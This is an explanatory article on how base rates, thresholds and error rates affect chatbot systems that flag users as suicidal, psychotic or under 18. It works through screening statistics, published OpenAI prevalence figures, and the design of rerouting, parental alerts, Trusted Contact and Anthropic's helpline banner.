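# Base rates and the errors of systems that flag chatbot users as suicidal, psychotic or under 18

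## What does it mean for a system to flag a user as at risk?

Distress detection automatically searches chatbot conversations for signs of suicidal intent, self-harm, psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations) or mania (abnormally high mood and energy). Age prediction estimates from behaviour and account data whether a user is under 18. Both rely on a classifier, a program that sorts users or conversations into two groups. A flag means that the classifier has put a user or conversation in the at-risk group.

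A system that flags users as suicidal, psychotic or under 18 will wrongly flag some people and miss others. How often each error happens depends on the quality of the classifier, on what the flag is supposed to mean, and on how common the condition or age group is among the users. If it is rare, most flags can be wrong even when the classifier is accurate. Medicine already has a vocabulary for these questions, developed for screening tests, and most of it applies here unchanged.

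### From a conversation to a score, and from a score to a flag

A classifier turns data into a score, usually between 0 and 1. To build one that detects distress, developers collect messages that people have labelled as suicidal or not, and adjust the program's internal weights until it gives high scores to the messages labelled suicidal and low scores to the rest. The program then scores every new message. Age prediction relies mostly on a record of use. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists, among other signals, how long an account has existed, the hours at which someone is active and the user's stated age. None of these proves a user's age, but each can change the score slightly.

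The score can be read as a probability only if the classifier is well calibrated. In a well-calibrated spam filter, for example, about 75 of every 100 emails with a score of 0.75 really are spam. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson from its machine learning course, interprets a spam filter's scores this way. But if developers train a classifier on a set of messages in which half are suicidal, then run it on a population in which hardly any are, its scores will usually be much too high to read as probabilities.

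The score has no effect until someone picks a threshold, the value above which the system flags. In Google's example, one email scores 0.51 and another 0.99. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the second. According to Google's lesson, 0.5 is a poor choice when one kind of mistake is more harmful than the other, or when the thing being detected is rare. Both are true of suicidal intent. Data alone can't determine the right threshold, because the choice depends partly on how we weigh inconveniencing users who aren't at risk against missing users who are.

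Sometimes a system's threshold is implicit in its written instructions. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of real conversations with an AI therapist called Ash, used a language model to judge transcripts as an expert clinical psychologist would and to output 1 if a transcript needed a flag and 0 if it did not. The instructions included warnings that a flag is jarring and distressing for someone who is not suicidal, and that a person at genuine risk may deny or play down the danger. A sterner warning about false alarms would probably make the model flag fewer people, but only a test would show how many fewer. A policy can also imply a threshold. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced that ChatGPT would give users the under-18 version wherever there was doubt about their age, which is in effect a low threshold.

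Error rates also depend on what the system scores. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, distinguishes a single exchange, a longer conversation, several sessions and a whole account. A low error rate per message can mean a very high error rate per person. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1 in 100 harmless messages. If the errors are independent, a user who sends 100 harmless messages has about a 63% chance of at least one false flag. In practice the errors cluster, since the same person tends to write in the same way. The examples below count people rather than messages.

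### The four outcomes

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 1,000 users, 100 of whom are under 18, and an age classifier flags 125 accounts.

| | Under 18 | 18 or over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 true positives | 45 false positives | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 false negatives | 855 true negatives | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

"Positive" means only that the system raised a flag, and "true" means that the system was right. In age detection, a false positive is an adult whom the system treats as a minor, and a false negative is a minor whom it treats as an adult.

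The column headed "Under 18" requires a way of knowing who is under 18 that does not depend on the classifier. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, calls this the reference standard. He avoids the older name, "gold standard", because the supposedly definitive test can itself be faulty. The condition that defines the columns is called the target condition. It need not be a disease. In *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, a tutorial on diagnostic statistics, it can be any status of a patient, including death.

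All the terms that follow are ratios of cells in the table.

- Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of the screened population that has the target condition: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. Machine learning papers call it recall.
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the system leaves alone: 855 of 900, or 95%.
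- The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the system flags: 45 of 900, or 5%. It is always one minus specificity.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition: 80 of 125, or 64%. Machine learning papers call it precision.
- The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate: 80% over 5%, or 16. A flag multiplies the odds of the condition by this factor. Before the flag the odds that a user is a minor are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9; among flagged users they are 80 to 45, which is 16 to 9.

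People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. Here 5% of adults get a flag, yet 36% of flags (45 of 125) land on adults. The first figure divides the 45 flagged adults by all adults, and the second divides them by all flagged users. Trevethan attributes the similar confusion of sensitivity with positive predictive value to a logical error, like inferring that a four-legged animal is probably a dog because a dog probably has four legs. Likewise, even if a system flags most minors, most of the users it flags may not be minors. The gap between the two measures can be very wide. His table of published results includes a test for shoulder pain with a sensitivity of 96% and a positive predictive value of 15%.

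"Accuracy", the share of all users whom the system classifies correctly, is even less informative. The system in the table is 93.5% accurate (935 of 1,000 users), but a program that never flagged anyone would be 90% accurate on the same users and miss every minor.

Moving the threshold changes the counts in the cells. If the operator raises it so that the system flags only 50 of the minors and 9 of the adults, positive predictive value rises to 85% (50 of 59), but the system misses half of the minors. If the operator lowers it so that the system flags 95 minors and 180 adults, the system misses only 5 minors, but about two in three flags fall on adults. Raising the threshold never adds a flag, true or false, so reducing false alarms this way usually means missing more cases. Reducing both kinds of error requires a classifier that separates the two groups better.

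### What the flag is supposed to detect

Everyone agrees what being under 18 means, but the target conditions for distress detection are harder to define. Researchers and companies switch between three of them, sometimes within a paragraph: what a person has said, what state the person is in, and what the person will do.

The evidence for a stated suicide plan is all in the text, so the reference standard is the judgment of a careful reader, or of several in case they disagree. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) uses this kind of target when it gives figures for conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". Readers still have to decide how severe a statement is. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a range that runs from self-harm without any wish to die, through a passive wish to be dead, to active thoughts, planning,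 preparation and an attempt, and they note that a person can move along it in both directions within one conversation. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) tests how well automated tools separate four grades of severity, which it labels indicator, ideation, behaviour and attempt. It measures this with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. Standard moderation tools scored 0.71 to 0.73 on attempts, partly because they put too many samples in that class, and only 0.40 to 0.42 on indicators, the low-risk mentions. Ideation was hardest for every method, and none scored above 0.33, though the exact figures should be treated with caution because there were only 54 ideation samples. A yes-or-no flag doesn't show these differences in severity, and its meaning depends on which grades someone has decided to count as yes.

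Being under 18, being psychotic and currently having suicidal thoughts are facts about a person, whether or not the person mentions them. A birth certificate can establish age, but determining whether someone is psychotic takes a clinician, and the answer can change within weeks. According to *Reading Between the Signs* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration treats the Columbia scale, a list of direct questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour, as the gold standard for assessing suicide risk in clinical trials, while the European Psychiatric Association recommends clinical interviews. A chatbot company ordinarily has neither scale results nor interviews for its users. Researchers who work with social media posts have the same difficulty, and many have used online behaviour as a proxy for a diagnosis. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025) criticises this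 practice because a model trained on proxies may predict them well but still be poor at finding people who are ill. High accuracy in classifying what people write is therefore weak evidence that a system can identify their actual condition or age.

Predicting whether someone will attempt suicide requires a time limit (this week, this year, ever), and the only reference standard is what happens later. A flag that brings help may also prevent the attempt, and the record will then show a false positive, a problem that doesn't arise when a system flags statements or diagnoses. Forecasting is hard for experts too. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that three or four in every hundred people at high risk go on to die by suicide within a couple of years. Judging all hundred to be in danger may be right, but predicting that each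 will die by suicide within that time would be wrong about 96 or 97 of them.

### One message, several verdicts

Suppose a 41-year-old novelist pastes a line from her draft into a chatbot and asks whether it sounds too calm: "By Sunday the letters will be written, and nobody will have to worry about me again." The system flags the message.

If the target is text that expresses a suicide plan, the flag is right, because the line expresses one. If the target is a user's own plan, the flag is wrong, because the plan belongs to a character. To have a chance of distinguishing the two, a classifier has to score more than the line, such as a whole conversation that includes several chapters of the novel. If the target is a person who is suicidal now, the flag is wrong if the novelist is well, but the line doesn't show whether that is so. People in danger sometimes present their questions as something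 else. Saltz and Leibowicz cite the writer Django Ellenhorn, who was actively suicidal when he told a chatbot that he was a student doing research. If the target is a suicide attempt within the year, nobody can yet say whether the flag is right.

A company may also deliberately choose a target that includes a novelist writing about suicide. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, says its detection is aimed at moments when support resources may be helpful, and it includes fiction with significant themes of suicide. By that definition the novelist is a true positive, although she is not at risk. Widening the target in this way turns false positives into true positives without any change to the software, so a precision figure means little unless the reader knows what the system was meant to detect.

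Her age also matters. According to Altman, OpenAI's policy is that an adult who wants help with a story that depicts a suicide should get it, but a teenager should not get a discussion of suicide even for creative writing. If a system mistakenly flagged the 41-year-old as under 18, she would not get help with her draft.

### What a flag can set off

The mildest response is to show a helpline number in a banner above an otherwise unchanged conversation. A company can also pass the conversation to a different model, restrict what the chatbot will discuss or depict, or ask the user to prove their age. It can alert a parent or a contact the user chose in advance, or call emergency services. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police. However, Altman had said in September 2025 that OpenAI would contact the authorities about a suicidal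 minor if harm was imminent and it could not reach the parents.

A person may check the flag before the system makes a more serious response. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes this kind of review for alerts to a user's chosen contact. The reviewer acts as a second test, with their own sensitivity and false positive rate. The alerts that go out can be correct much more often than the original flags, but each genuine case the reviewer dismisses adds a false negative.

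## Why can most flags be wrong when the detector is accurate?

A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 90% of the people who have the target condition and 1% of those who don't. If one user in 1,000 has the condition, about eleven of every twelve flags are wrong, because 1% of the unaffected users is a much larger group than 90% of the affected ones.

### Counting the flags

At a prevalence of 0.1%, 1,000 out of a million users have the condition, and the detector flags 900 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 users without the condition, which is 9,990 people. Of the 10,890 flags, 900 are right, so the positive predictive value is 8.3%. Here is the same detector at four prevalences, again for a million users.

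| Prevalence | Users with the condition | True flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

True flags fall by a factor of a thousand across the rows, but false flags hardly change because at least nine users in ten are unaffected in every row.

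The top row resembles age prediction on a service where about one user in ten is a minor. A detector this good would be right about most of the people it flagged there. Suicidal planning belongs much further down the table, since OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of it. Even with a high positive predictive value, a detector can wrongly flag many people. At 10% prevalence, this one flags 9,000 unaffected people per million users, so a service with 500 million users would treat 4.5 million adults as minors. That number depends mostly on the false positive rate and the size of the service, while prevalence heavily affects the share of flags that are wrong.

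### Bayes' rule and the odds form

The size of the service drops out of the calculation of positive predictive value. Dividing every count by a million turns the counts into shares of the population, and the calculation becomes Bayes' rule:

positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

The top of the fraction is the share of all users who get a true flag, and the bottom adds the share who get a false one. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the fraction is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or 8.3% again.

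The same rule is easier to use with odds. Among flagged users, the odds of having the condition are the true flags divided by the false flags, and this ratio splits into two parts:

odds after a flag = prevalence / (1 − prevalence) × sensitivity / false positive rate

The left-hand part is the odds before the flag, and the right-hand part is the likelihood ratio. *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) recommends this form for working out how likely a study's positive finding is to be true, and the same algebra applies to flags. The detector assumed here has a likelihood ratio of 90% over 1%, or 90. At 0.1% prevalence, a flag moves the odds from 1:999 to 90:999, or about 1:11. At 10% prevalence, it moves them from 1:9 to 10:1.

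So a flag is equally strong evidence in both populations, but it takes more evidence to make the condition likely where it is rarer. A flag that is probably wrong can still be informative. If a user's chance of being suicidal was 1 in 1,000 before the flag, it is about 1 in 12 afterward, which is a good reason to look more closely, though not necessarily to call the police.

Not being flagged is also evidence. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* defines the likelihood ratio for a negative result as one minus sensitivity, divided by specificity. Here it is about 0.1, so going unflagged cuts the odds that a user is a true case roughly tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,900. An unflagged user is very unlikely to be a true case, mainly because true cases were already rare before the detector ran.

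### How low must the false positive rate be?

At least half of the flags are right when the true flags equal or outnumber the false ones. Rearranging the odds formula gives the condition for this:

false positive rate ≤ sensitivity × prevalence / (1 − prevalence)

With a sensitivity of 90% and a prevalence of 10%, a detector's false positive rate can be as high as 10% before most flags are wrong. The maximum falls to 0.91% at a prevalence of 1%, 0.09% at 0.1%, and 0.009% at 0.01%. When a condition is rare, prevalence / (1 − prevalence) is almost the same as prevalence. So as a rule of thumb, most flags are wrong if the detector wrongly flags a larger share of unaffected people than the share of the population that has the condition, even if it catches everyone who has it. An operator who wants nine flags in ten to be right has to divide the maximum false positive rate by nine.

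Even confirming that a detector meets such a standard is hard. Suppose a developer runs it on 1,000 unaffected users and gets no false flags. A detector whose actual false positive rate is 0.3% would produce that result about one time in twenty, so the developer can't confidently rule out a rate that high. At 0.1% prevalence and 90% sensitivity, a rate of 0.3% would make about three in four flags wrong. To tell 0.09% from 0.3% with any confidence, the developer needs many thousands of unaffected users whose status someone has checked.

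An older source for the break-even condition is Meehl and Rosen (1955), *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, which examined the tests that clinical psychologists used to classify patients. Meehl and Rosen pointed out that a clinician can often be very accurate using base rates alone, by giving every patient the most common diagnosis. They called a test efficient only if it led to more correct decisions than this. They complained that they could seldom tell whether published tests met this requirement, partly because the literature "virtually never reported" base rates. Rosen had applied similar reasoning to the prediction of suicide in 1954.

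For a condition that fewer than half of people have, their requirement is almost the same as the break-even condition. Never flagging anyone produces one error for each affected person. Each true flag removes one of those errors and each false flag adds one, so a detector reduces the total only if its true flags outnumber its false ones. At a prevalence of 0.1%, never flagging anyone produces 1,000 errors per million users, while the assumed detector produces 10,090 (100 misses and 9,990 false flags).

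Meehl and Rosen's requirement is a good test of whether a detector increases the number of correct classifications, but it doesn't settle whether the detector is worth having. Following it here would mean switching the detector off, but it gives a missed suicidal user the same weight as an unwanted helpline banner, and hardly anyone would accept that.

### Why specificity matters more than sensitivity

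At 0.1% prevalence, raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% lifts positive predictive value only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Keeping sensitivity at 90% and raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% lifts positive predictive value to 47%, and a specificity of 99.99% lifts it to 90%. At a given prevalence, positive predictive value depends on the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. Sensitivity can grow by only a ninth from 90%, while the false positive rate can fall by a factor of ten or a hundred. Sensitivity still determines how many affected people the system misses, so a developer who looks only at whether flags are correct could end up with a detector that rarely flags anyone, even though its flags are nearly always correct.

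In practice, the quickest way to raise specificity is to raise the threshold, which lowers sensitivity. The size of the drop depends on how much the scores of affected and unaffected users overlap. Suppose the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give the assumed detector 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Moving the threshold then has the following effects on a million users, 1,000 of whom have the condition.

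| False positive rate | True flags | Missed | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 975 | 25 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 698 | 302 | 999 | 41% |
| 0.01% | 456 | 544 | 100 | 82% |

The operator would have to miss about 350 of the 1,000 affected people for half of the flags to be right. Finding 975 of the 1,000 would mean also flagging almost 50,000 unaffected people.

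The bell curves probably overstate the detector's accuracy at high thresholds. A suicide note that a novelist writes for a character can score as high as a real one, and if enough users write text like this, raising the threshold will remove real cases about as fast as false ones.

An operator can also try to raise the prevalence by screening only a higher-risk group, for instance people who have already mentioned suicide. If 5% of that group were suicidal and the detector kept its error rates, its positive predictive value would be 83%. Its error rates would probably rise, however, because people who mention suicide without being suicidal are the hardest to distinguish from those in danger. The screening would also miss anyone at risk who had never mentioned suicide.

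In a footnote to its October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI wrote that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. It compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The detector assumed here would flag 111 healthy people for each sick one. The post gives no precision or recall figures for OpenAI's own system, so readers can't work out what share of that system's flags are right.

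The footnote supports a warning in the main text that small differences in measurement can greatly change the rates OpenAI reports. At a true prevalence of 0.1%, the assumed detector flags 1.09% of users, almost eleven times the real share. If its false positive rate fell to 0.1%, it would still flag 0.19%, about double the real share. Anyone who counts flags to estimate how common a rare condition is has to correct for the false ones, and a small mistake in the assumed false positive rate can make the estimate badly wrong.

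### Errors per message, per user and per year

The discussion so far assumes that the detector scores each user once, but a chatbot company may score the same person every week or every time they send a message.

Suppose the false positive rate is 0.1% per user per week. If errors are independent from week to week, an unaffected user has a 0.999^52, or 94.9%, chance of going a year without a false flag. About 5% of unaffected users therefore get at least one. With 100 million unaffected users, that is about 5 million people a year, nearly all of whom are flagged only once.

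At the other extreme, the detector might wrongly flag the same people every week because they always write in a way that it misclassifies. It would then wrongly flag only 100,000 of the 100 million people, but each of them 52 times. Either way, there are 5.2 million false flags.

Reality is probably somewhere in between. Suppose 2% of unaffected users write horror fiction, work on a crisis line or make dark jokes. The detector wrongly flags 5% of this group each week and never wrongly flags anyone else. The overall weekly rate is still 0.1%, but over a year 93% of the group, or 1.9% of all unaffected users, get at least one false flag. The group's members average 2.6 each. A company that publishes only its weekly rate doesn't show whether its false flags are spread across many people or repeatedly affect the same few.

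How much a second flag adds also depends on whether the detector repeats its errors. If the errors are independent, each flag multiplies the odds of the condition by the likelihood ratio. At 0.1% prevalence, one flag from the assumed detector raises the chance of the condition to 8.3%, and a second raises it to 89%, provided the person's condition lasts from one screening to the next. If the detector wrongly flags the same horror writer every week, the second flag adds almost nothing. For the same reason, a human reviewer helps most when their mistakes differ from the detector's.

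The numbers also look very different when the unit is messages instead of weeks. If a detector wrongly flags 1 harmless message in 10,000 and its errors are independent, an unaffected user who sends 50 messages a week has a 0.01% chance of a false flag per message, 0.5% per week and 23% per year. A company could truthfully publish any of these figures for the same detector.

Prevalence changes with the unit too. OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.07% of weekly users but only 0.01% of messages. Sensitivity also changes, because a detector has several chances to flag a person who sends several telling messages. Positive predictive value should therefore be calculated with prevalence, sensitivity and the false positive rate all in the same unit. Assuming a sensitivity of 90%, combining the user prevalence of 0.07% with the per-message false positive rate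 of 0.01% gives a positive predictive value of 86%. Using the correct weekly false positive rate of 0.5% per user gives 11%.

### Why people miss this

Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect, which means judging how likely something is without giving enough weight to how common it is. One version is confusing sensitivity with positive predictive value. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* traces this observation back to Meehl and Rosen, who noticed the confusion among their colleagues.

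The best-known example is a problem about breast cancer screening. In one version, 1% of women at routine screening have cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. A woman with a positive mammogram then has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, cite an earlier report by David Eddy that 95 out of 100 physicians estimated this chance at between 70% and 80%.

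*Medical student syndrome* (2026) links base-rate neglect to the representativeness heuristic, the habit of estimating probability by how closely a case fits a stereotype. A message that sounds like something a suicidal person would write seems likely to come from one, and readers don't think of the thousands of other people who might have written it.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage offered a different explanation, that the usual way of presenting the problem makes it needlessly hard. They imagined a physician in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 people, 10 of them with a disease. Of those 10, 8 had a particular symptom, and so did 95 of the 990 healthy people. When a new patient has the symptom, the physician can estimate the chance of disease from just two of these counts, as 8 out of 8 + 95, or 7.8%. She doesn't need to consider the base rate separately, because the counts already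 contain it. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that human minds evolved to learn from counts like these, and that percentages are too recent an invention for us to handle easily. The evolutionary claim is hard to test, but the prediction that counts would help held up fairly well. When they gave the problems as counts to people with no statistical training, up to half of the answers came from correct Bayesian reasoning. Physicians did about as well, with 46% reaching the right answer from counts in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999).

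Counts help, but pooled results from later experiments are less encouraging, with about 24% of people solving such problems from counts and 4% from percentages. Even specialists make mistakes when they interpret an automated detector's results. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022) told 28 radiologists how common breast cancer was in a group of patients (0.5% or 5%), how often a hypothetical detector caught it, how often it gave false alarms, and whether it had marked a particular mammogram as positive. The rates were given both as decimals and as counts, such as 5 in 1,000. The radiologists' estimates of the chance of cancer were on average 30 percentage points too high, and the tenfold difference in base rates had no significant effect on them.

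Base-rate neglect didn't account for all of the radiologists' errors. Some overestimated the chance of cancer even after a negative result from a detector that never missed a case, when the right answer was zero. The task was also artificial, because the radiologists saw no mammograms and had to state a probability, whereas at work they decide whether to recall a patient. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* (2026) also found that many surgeons neglected base rates, to varying degrees. People who review a chatbot's flags may do better or worse than either group, but it would be unwise to assume that they will correct for prevalence unprompted.

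The way developers test detectors can hide the problem even from someone who reasons correctly. Test sets for classifiers often fix the size of each group in advance, which Gigerenzer and Hoffrage distinguish from counting cases as they naturally occur. On a test set of 1,000 suicidal and 1,000 other users, the assumed detector would produce 900 true flags and 10 false ones, a precision of 99%. In a population where 0.1% of users are suicidal, its precision would be 8.3%.

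A company with a working detector can estimate its positive predictive value without knowing the prevalence, the sensitivity or the false positive rate. It can check a random sample of 1,000 flags, and if 83 are right, the estimate is 8.3%. Finding out how many people the detector misses takes far more work, because the company has to check users it didn't flag. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it would have to check about 9,900 of them, on average, to find one person the detector missed.

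## How rare are signs of suicidal intent and psychosis in chatbot use, and how are they detected?

Most of what outsiders know about how often chatbot users show signs of suicidal intent or psychosis comes from an October 2025 post by OpenAI. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and that about 0.07% show "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represent about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

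### What the estimates count

OpenAI gave a second set of figures per message, and a third category for people who seem too attached to the chatbot.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (wider definition) |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the first row, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show how many such messages an affected user sends. For psychosis and mania, the definitions match. Assuming the average user sends 35 messages a week, 0.01% of messages works out to roughly five a week for each affected user. One person can show signs in several categories, so adding up the rows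 would count some people more than once.

Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 doesn't give a reliable yearly total, because the same people may be counted in more than one week. If 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal planning each week, the yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million (the same people every week) to about 62 million (different people every week). OpenAI hasn't published anything that would narrow this range.

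All of these figures are counts of what people write, not of diagnoses. Someone with psychosis who only asks ChatGPT for recipes won't appear in the 0.07%, but someone who writes a convincing first-person story about being followed might. Press coverage often left out the exact definition. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* is an example, since many people, including students, bereaved relatives and novelists, talk about suicide without showing any sign of planning it. The number who discuss suicide must be higher than 1.2 million, and the number in danger could be higher or lower.

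Chatbot conversations can also reveal things that nobody around the user knows. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide in February 2025. According to her mother, Rottenberg's therapist did not know she was suicidal. Her family learned how much she had been struggling only months after her death, when her best friend found her long conversations with ChatGPT on her laptop. A count based on conversations could include people like her whom a count based on medical records would miss.

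OpenAI called the figures an initial analysis and warned that they might change materially as its definitions, methods and user base changed. No newer estimate seems to have replaced them. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts the number of weekly users above 900 million but gives no new figure for distress. In August 2026 NPR was still applying the 0.15% to that larger total, which gives 1.35 million people a week. This assumes the rate held steady while ChatGPT added 100 million users. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026, but the figures in The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* concern time spent, break reminders and schoolwork rather than distress.

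The Cyberbullying Research Center, which studies online harm to young people, credited OpenAI with being one of the few major companies to publish numbers this detailed. Steven Adler, a former safety research lead at OpenAI, has warned against relying too much on such disclosures because companies are more inclined to publish material that makes them look good. Raicu quotes his warning in *About Chatbot Psychosis* and points out that the subtitle of OpenAI's disclosure advertised a 65–80% reduction in inadequate replies. OpenAI's estimates may still be roughly right, but outsiders can't check them without access to the conversations.

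### Changing which model answers

ChatGPT has a router, software that chooses which model answers. In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that the router would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before replying. It would do this whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI said it chose reasoning models because they had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests and were harder to trick.

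Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained how its router works in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Each message is routed separately. When a conversation turns to a sensitive or emotional topic, the router can send the message to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics. The switch is temporary, and ChatGPT will name the active model if the user asks.

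OpenAI had first presented rerouting as a safeguard for moments of acute distress, but Turley described it as covering sensitive and emotional topics in general, as The Decoder, a news site about AI, pointed out. Far more people write about something sad than are in acute distress, so most of the people whose messages are rerouted are probably in no danger. OpenAI later started sending the sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, according to TMCnet's *GPT-5 Instant Expands Support for Sensitive Conversations*.

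A router that looks at one conversation can't connect it with what the same person wrote last week, so OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries". When a conversation contains signs of serious risk, a model trained for the task writes a short factual note. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time, and ChatGPT can use it in later conversations if it becomes relevant to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT may then respond more carefully to a request that looks harmless on its own.

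Carrying notes forward from earlier chats should help ChatGPT identify people whose risk shows only across several conversations. But if the model wrongly notes that a novelist has been planning her own suicide, the error may affect her next few conversations as well as the current one. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes. That is reassuring about everyday chats, but it doesn't show how often ChatGPT creates a note about someone who isn't at risk.

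### Alerting a parent or a chosen contact

Rerouting involves only the user and the chatbot, while OpenAI's two alert systems also involve other people. In both systems, a human reviewer reads the case before OpenAI notifies anyone outside the company.

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes the first system, which began in September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager agree to link their accounts, automated detection looks for signs that the teenager might be thinking about self-harm. If it finds any, a small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and push notification, unless the parents have opted out. OpenAI acknowledged that it might sometimes raise an alarm when there was no real danger, but said it preferred this to staying silent, which amounts to choosing a low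 threshold.

In August 2026 OpenAI extended its alerts to parents to cover conversations about disordered eating. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, by the child-safety nonprofit Common Sense Media, listed what was still unknown about the alerts, including how many families had linked accounts, how long alerts took to arrive and how often the system failed to send one when it should have. The number of linked accounts matters as much as the quality of the classifier. If one in ten teenagers at risk had a linked account, and the detector and reviewers together caught 80% of those, parents would hear about only 8% of the teenagers at risk. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reported that alerts failed on its testers' new linked accounts, though OpenAI disputes the testing. Character.AI, whose users chat with fictional characters, had already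 introduced parental controls in March 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*.

Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began to roll out in May 2026, is for adults and works in this order:

1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings, and that person has a week to accept the invitation.
2. Automated monitoring looks for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
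3. If it finds some, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact directly and suggests ways to start the conversation.
4. A small team of trained reviewers examines the case. OpenAI aims to finish this within an hour.
5. If the reviewers agree that there may be a serious concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text or app notification.

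The contact receives a general statement that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way and a request to check in. The message includes no quotations or transcripts. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

ChatGPT tells the user that their contact might be messaged (step 3) before reviewers check the flag (step 4), so a wrongly flagged user gets this notice even if the reviewers stop the message. This order makes sense because the early notice gives someone who really is in danger a chance to reach out without waiting for a reviewer. But it also means that the automated detector's false positive rate matters even if the reviewers never make a mistake.

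### Showing a helpline banner

Anthropic described a simpler system for Claude in December 2025. A small AI model, separate from the one that writes the replies, scans active conversations on Claude.ai. When it detects possible suicidal thoughts, or fiction centred on suicide or self-harm, the user sees a banner with options to chat with a trained professional, call a helpline or look up services in their own country. ThroughLine, which maintains a network of helplines in more than 170 countries, supplies the listings.

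Anthropic's protocol also covers users who want to help somebody else in distress. A woman who asks how to talk to her suicidal brother should see the banner, because a helpline may be useful to her too. Showing it to a novelist writing about suicide has little downside, and the classifier then doesn't have to distinguish fiction from stories about the author.

This broad definition is suitable for showing a banner but would be suitable for few other responses. If Anthropic used the same flags to alert relatives, it would contact the relatives of many people who were only writing fiction. The share of users who see the banner would also be a poor estimate of the share who are suicidal, even if the classifier applied its own definition perfectly.

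### What the published percentages measure

All of these systems have false positive rates. OpenAI and Anthropic have published many percentages alongside their descriptions of the systems, but most of them measure what the chatbot writes after a user has raised a sensitive subject, so they can't be used to work out how often the systems flag users wrongly.

In the October 2025 post, OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 model scored 91% on suicide and self-harm and 92% on other mental health emergencies. An automated grader checked whether the model's replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind complied with OpenAI's rules. OpenAI chose conversations likely to draw out bad replies and warned that the error rates were not representative of ordinary use. ABC7 News nevertheless told its audience that ChatGPT fails to direct people to helplines 9% of the time. This applies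 a failure rate from unusually hard cases to all users and treats every failure as a missing referral, although the grader was checking several conditions.

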